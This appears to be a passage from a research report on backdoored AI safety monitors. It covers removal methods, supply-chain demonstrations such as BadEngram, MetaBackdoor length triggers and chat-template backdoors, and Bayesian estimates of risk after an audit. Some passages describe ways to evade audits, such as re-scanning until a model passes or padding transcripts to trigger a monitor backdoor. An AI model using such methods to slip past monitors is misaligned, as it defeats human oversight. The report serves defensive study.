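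A buyer who fine-tunes the network would quickly notice that no weight had changed after the first step, which doesn't happen with an ordinary trained model. The planter could disguise the three copies by reordering their internal units, but the zero gradients would remain. The buyer could then delete two copies and the vote, and train the third. The proof also assumes units that output only 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply directly to a monitor that returns a graded score.

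The signature backdoor can resist fine-tuning in a less conspicuous way. Training examples contain no valid signatures, so the verifier's final unit always outputs zero. If that unit is a ReLU or a simple threshold, the verifier's weights receive no gradient, while the rest of the network trains normally. Pruning units that are inactive on clean data could disconnect the verifier, unless the planter designed it to keep its final unit active. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their two weight-based backdoors can also be made to persist.

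### Retraining language models

Backdoors planted through training are less persistent, though how long they last varies. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

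Several groups have tried to speed this up by planting a second backdoor. The defender trains the suspect model to respond to a trigger the defender chose, then trains that response away, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. One reason to expect this, given in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), is that the triggers of two backdoors with the same kind of payload can change the model's activations in very similar ways. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one trigger can greatly weaken others in the same model.

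*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* measured the two steps separately in 115 experiments. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning the defender's backdoor removed almost all of the rest. The original never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately match its type. The auditor of a monitor does know the payload, so they could at least plant a trigger that makes the monitor give harmful transcripts a low score.

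Antipov's Russian news report from November 2026, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), describes three more methods. Li and Kim's method, from *Purifying generative LLMs from backdoors without prior knowledge or clean reference* (2026), requires the least from the defender. They make several copies of the suspect model, train each to respond to a different trigger, and compare the changes with those in control copies. Components that change in the same way for different triggers probably help turn a trigger into a payload. Li and Kim suppress those components and briefly fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks to repair the damage. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* describes this approach as computationally intensive, but copying and retraining a small monitor several times may be practical.

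Antipov's report also describes a method for a team that trains a model on data it does not trust. The team adds a few specialised blocks to the model and steers the backdoor into one of them during training, then switches that block off. In most tests, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%.

### What removal does to a clean monitor

Antipov also describes a method that removes suspicious directions from an adapter's weights without retraining. It reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to below 10%, but the backdoor may remain. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), which studies an edit that removes an adapter's strongest direction, distinguishes suppressing a backdoor from erasing it, because a suppressed backdoor can become active again.

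The same edit also damaged an adapter that had no backdoor. That adapter made a model give short replies, averaging 56 characters, but after the edit the average rose to 119 as the model drifted back towards its wordier original style. The strongest direction in a clean adapter probably holds much of what the model learned in fine-tuning, which in a monitor could be the ability to recognise an attack. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* therefore advises screening adapters first and editing only the suspicious ones, which makes the safeguard depend on detection again.

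Other methods try to avoid this damage by being more selective. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a prototype of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models and suppresses only the parts of the suspect model's weights that resemble it. The paper reports little loss of performance in clean models. But the defender has to create the pairs, so a backdoor unlike those in the pairs might escape. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the direction in activations that controls refusals between an adapted model and its trusted base model. That direction shifted much further in five backdoored adapters than in the one clean adapter tested. A monitor that only returns a score never refuses anything, so this comparison may not work on it.

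After applying any of these methods, an operator can measure the harm by testing the monitor's catch rate, but without the trigger they can't measure how well the method protects against the backdoor.

### Copying the answers into a clean model

A defender can also mix the suspect model's weights with those of another model. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method, Fine-mixing, which uses a clean pretrained model for this and then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. *Lethe* (2025) trains a benign model on clean data amounting to less than 10% of the training samples and merges it with the suspect model. Both methods dilute the suspicious weights but keep some of them.

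Distillation lets the operator discard the vendor's weights completely. The operator runs the vendor's monitor on a large set of transcripts, then trains their own model to give the same scores. This saves them from labelling the transcripts by hand, and it works even if the vendor offers the monitor only as an online service.

Queries provably can't detect the signature backdoor, so a new model trained on the outputs of the vendor's monitor will almost certainly be the same as one trained on the outputs of a monitor without the backdoor. The vendor's key won't work on the new model. This guarantee requires the operator to choose the transcripts without the vendor's help and to start from a base model they trust. The new model will also copy the original monitor's ordinary mistakes.

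The guarantee does not cover a trigger that occurs in ordinary text. If the vendor's monitor passes harmful code whenever the date is 2024, and some of the operator's harmful transcripts have that date, the new model will learn the same rule from the scores.

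## How much confidence a clean audit gives

None of these safeguards proves that a particular monitor has no backdoor, so the operator has to estimate how likely one is. After a clean audit, the estimate depends on how likely a backdoor was before the audit and how likely the audit was to catch one. Attacks outside the laboratory might give some idea of how likely a backdoor was before the audit.

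### Confirmed attacks and demonstrations

The best-documented attacks on AI developers' supply chains have targeted software, not weights. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two credential-stealing versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents, which has more than 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that three security companies caught the malicious versions. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that a group linked to North Korea inserted a malicious package into 131 AI framework packages.

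Neither attack planted a trigger in a model, but the first could have helped someone do so. The stolen files included credentials for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a thief could use them to replace a model's weights. Help Net Security reports no case of this.

Published work on backdoored weights, by contrast, consists largely of demonstrations. In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues described how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presented the Lazarus technique, which Microsoft has not seen attackers use. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Microsoft credits an AI coding agent with discovering most of that threat by itself, so attackers may need less expertise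 than the technique suggests.

Some recent language models store learned values in a large table, look them up by the last few tokens, and use a gate to control how strongly the values affect the model's activations. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in this mechanism by changing only the parameters that transform and gate the values. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, those were 0.019% of the total.

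The trigger was the string "ZQV-7192", and the payload was compliance with harmful requests. The backdoored model complied with 47.8% of 115 test requests from one benchmark when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. A second version, trained for another benchmark, complied with 64% of 50 requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. An auditor who compared only the rest of the model with the original would find no difference. Fogel and colleagues aimed to show that such a backdoor can exist and did not try to estimate how many there are.

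Adapters are an easier target because they are small and people often download them from strangers. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces another group's adapter, which makes an agent secretly transfer data while writing a normal reply. In Red Hat's version, the data were invented and the transfer tool only wrote to a local file. Both companies sell security products, and neither a detection method nor a reproduction shows that attackers have distributed such adapters.

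*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes the closest case to a backdoored monitor, a 1.5-billion-parameter prompt-injection classifier with poisoned training data. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The classifier remained accurate on clean inputs, but any RFC reference activated the backdoor. Similar references to ISO or NIST documents did not, so an auditor who tested only those might wrongly conclude that citations were harmless.

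No publicly confirmed case of a deliberately planted, hidden trigger in widely used weights appears to exist. The nearest candidate is DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. Underhill (2025), in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, reports that mentioning topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs increased severe flaws in its code by nearly 50%, even when the task had nothing to do with them. These mentions act somewhat like a trigger, but the increase does not show that anyone planted one, because training a model to avoid political topics might accidentally disturb its other answers.

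### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

An operator learns of a backdoor only if an auditor finds it or if the operator recognises that someone has used it. A single harmful transcript that gets past the monitor looks like an ordinary mistake, and few operators would investigate the weights because of it.

Malicious software is easier to recognise than a backdoored model because an analyst can read the code. The Python Package Index, which distributes the Microsoft toolkit, had already quarantined the first malicious version when the attacker uploaded the second. Nobody can read a model's weights as an analyst reads code, so the difference between the two records partly reflects how easy each kind of attack is to find.

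Suppose ten widely used models contained planted triggers and each trigger had a 2% chance of being publicly discovered by now. The chance that none had been found would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, compared with 100% if there were no triggers. The lack of known cases therefore lowers the odds that the ten triggers exist by less than a fifth.

A large scan of published models would be better evidence. If it finds no backdoors in *n* models, the rule of three puts the share of models with backdoors below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to backdoors that the scanner reliably catches.

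Attackers may also have had little reason to tamper with weights, which would be a more reassuring explanation for the lack of cases. An attacker who wants credentials can steal them immediately with a malicious package, whereas a backdoored model has to reach the right victim and then receive its trigger. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, so the starting probability has to be a judgement.

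### Turning a detection rate into a probability

The following inputs are illustrative, and none is an estimate from field data. Suppose that 1% of the monitors a buyer might receive have a backdoor. The audit catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of clean monitors. Among 10,000 monitors, the results would be:

| | Backdoor | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit raises an alarm | 90 | 495 |
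| Audit finds nothing | 10 | 9,405 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Of the 9,415 monitors that pass, 10 have a backdoor, so a monitor that passes has about a 0.11% chance of having one. An alarm is far from conclusive, because only 90 of the 585 flagged monitors, or about 15%, have a backdoor.

Now suppose that a fifth of the backdoors are computationally undetectable. By definition, an efficient audit can't flag monitors with these backdoors at a noticeably different rate from clean ones, so it flags 5% of them too. The calculation then has three steps.

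1. Of the 80 detectable backdoors, the audit misses 10%, which is 8.
2. Of the 20 undetectable ones, 95% pass, which is 19.
3. A total of 27 backdoored monitors pass alongside 9,405 clean ones, so the probability is 27/9,432, or about 0.29%.

The undetectable fifth now accounts for 19 of the 27 backdoors that remain. More audits will remove the other eight but cannot separate the 19 from the clean monitors. If every audit is independent and comes back clean, the probability falls as follows:

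| Clean audits | All backdoors detectable | One-fifth undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| 2 | 0.011% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.0012% | 0.20% |

The last column approaches 20/(20 + 9,900), or about 0.20%. Further audits raise false alarms on undetectable backdoors and clean monitors at the same rate, so the ratio of 20 to 9,900 never changes.

With these inputs, a clean audit can reduce the odds of a backdoor by a factor of five at most, because one backdoor in five is undetectable. The lowest probability of a backdoor after a clean audit also depends on the starting probability. If 10% of monitors had backdoors, it would be about 2.2%.

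### When audits miss the same triggers

The table assumes that audits miss backdoors independently. Audits that all look for unusual strings may miss the same triggers, in which case repeating them adds little. If three audits each catch 90% of backdoors but all miss the same 10%, the probability of a backdoor after three clean results is about 0.12%, rather than the 0.0012% that independent audits would give. The 0.12% is slightly higher than the probability after one clean audit, because the second and third audits wrongly flag some clean monitors but catch no more backdoored ones.

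MetaBackdoor, an attack from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, shows how several defences can share a weakness. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) explains that the length of the input triggers the backdoor. A text filter finds nothing suspicious in an input that is merely long. As few as 90 poisoned training examples can plant the backdoor. The researchers tried three existing defences, which either failed or caught the attack by accident.

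A length trigger would work well in a backdoored monitor because an agent can lengthen its transcript by doing unnecessary work. An auditor who thought of this could test for it by padding known harmful transcripts. But a clean monitor may also miss more attacks in long transcripts, so the auditor would need to compare the results with those of other monitors. Auditors therefore learn more from combining methods that miss different triggers than from running the same number of similar searches, although no combination of efficient tests removes the 0.20% limit.

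### When the planter knows the audit

A 90% catch rate is usually measured on backdoors that nobody designed to evade that audit. Microsoft advises having AI agents inspect weights, but Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not show that the agents would catch an attacker who designs around them. He also objected that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using the agents in practice.

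A planter can evade a public scanner without understanding how it works. They can run it on the backdoored monitor, retrain the monitor if the scanner raises an alarm, and release only a version that passes. If half of all planters did this and the scanner gave the same result each time, 55 of the 100 backdoored monitors would pass instead of 10, and a monitor that passed would have a 0.58% chance of being backdoored. If every planter did it, that chance would be 1.05%, slightly higher than before the audit.

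An auditor can keep some tests secret or choose them at random after receiving the monitor. The planter then cannot run the exact audit beforehand, so they have less assurance that the backdoor will pass it. But secret tests do not help against a computationally undetectable backdoor.

### When the test models were too easy

Published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted, often with only a few triggers, and success in auditing games varied greatly with how the target model was trained. If an audit that caught 90% of test backdoors catches only half of real ones, the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean result is 0.53% instead of 0.11%, even if no backdoors are undetectable.

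The published figure may also be an accuracy, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, while the calculation needs the two rates separately. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% accuracy on its own collection of 500 adapters. Its detector computes five statistics from an adapter's weight changes, compares them with those of benign adapters, and combines them into a score. If half of the adapters in a test had backdoors, a detector with 97% accuracy could have caught anywhere from 94% to 100% of the backdoored ones.

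A new model design can also allow a backdoor in a part of the model that the audit didn't cover. BadEngram's changes are outside the conventional weights, so a detector that examines only those weights would miss the changes, however well it performed on older models. The buyer needs to know which parts of the delivered model the audit covered.

### When the monitor changes after the audit

An audit result applies only to the files the auditor examined. If a team then fine-tunes the monitor, poisoned data can plant a new backdoor, and fine-tuning can also activate a dormant one. If the audit leaves a 0.29% probability that the monitor has a backdoor, and fine-tuning has an independent 0.5% chance of adding one, the total probability is about 0.8%, most of it from the fine-tuning.

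Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor that the audit missed. In the MetaBackdoor experiments, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. An operator should therefore audit the version they intend to deploy and check that nobody has altered it after the audit.

A cryptographic manifest, a list of file fingerprints signed by the publisher, can help with that check. Fogel and colleagues built a verifier that accepted the original Qwen files and rejected them after the BadEngram changes. They point out that the verifier cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the files when the publisher signed the list.

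### The opportunistic poisoner

How much confidence a clean audit gives also depends on who might have planted the backdoor. An opportunistic poisoner can put text on the web or examples in a shared dataset but does not control training, so they cannot choose the weights or the random numbers. They also do not have the finished monitor to test against an audit. If they can influence only the labels, Kaneko's theorem further limits them to rules that an efficient algorithm can learn.

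*Malice in Agentland* describes another route, in which the attacker poisons the environment where developers record agents' actions for training. A team that trains a monitor on recorded transcripts might collect poisoned ones this way. But the monitor would learn a backdoor only if the team also labelled harmful transcripts as benign, which the attacker may be unable to arrange.

A clean audit is most informative when the suspected attacker is a poisoner who cannot see the finished model. Such a poisoner's triggers tend to be learnable patterns, and the poisoner cannot easily remove near misses or other clues. If the audit catches 90% of these backdoors and passes 95% of models without one, a clean result reduces the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The remaining risk includes unusual triggers, such as input length, that the auditor did not think to test.

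### The malicious publisher

A malicious publisher controls everything in the download, so they can edit weights, add code, or choose the random numbers in a layer they never train. They can also run public scanners before release. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten poisoned examples to make an open model write exploitable code, in about an hour and for less than $100. The article describes the model as doing this reliably and doesn't mention a trigger, but a monitor that always failed would be much easier to catch than one with a hidden trigger.

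The publisher can also plant a backdoor without changing the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in the chat template, a small program that formats a conversation before the model reads it. An audit of the weights would not find it, although an auditor who read the template might notice the added instructions.

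A clean scan by itself gives little confidence that a careful publisher hasn't planted a backdoor. It gives more if the publisher claims to have fine-tuned a public model and the auditor can obtain the original. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors. A publisher who knows this could try to spread the changes out.

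### The insider

An insider with control of training can do everything a publisher can, and can act before the organisation signs its files. They may know or be able to influence which tests the auditors run. If the same organisation builds the agent and the monitor, the insider may also be able to put the trigger in the agent's instructions, so it reaches the monitor without an outside attacker.

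Comparing the weights with the originals or checking a signed manifest will not reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. A clean audit still rules out some carelessly planted backdoors, but it gives no assurance against an insider who uses an undetectable construction. That insider does have to get the construction past colleagues, who might ask why a monitor needs a frozen random layer.

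The table divides the 100 backdoored monitors among the three planters in illustrative shares. It assumes the audit catches 30% of publishers' backdoors and that all insiders' backdoors are undetectable.

| Planter | Backdoored monitors before the audit | Audit raises an alarm on | Backdoored monitors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic poisoner | 60 | 90% | 6 |
| Malicious publisher | 20 | 30% | 14 |
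| Insider | 20 | 5% | 19 |

The audit passes 39 backdoored monitors and 9,405 clean ones, so a monitor that passes has a 39/9,444, or about 0.41%, probability of being backdoored. Opportunistic poisoners planted most of the backdoors present before the audit, but insiders planted almost half of those it missed. If a buyer has good reason to rule out insiders, the probability falls to about 0.21%, a larger reduction than any number of additional scans could achieve against the insiders' backdoors.
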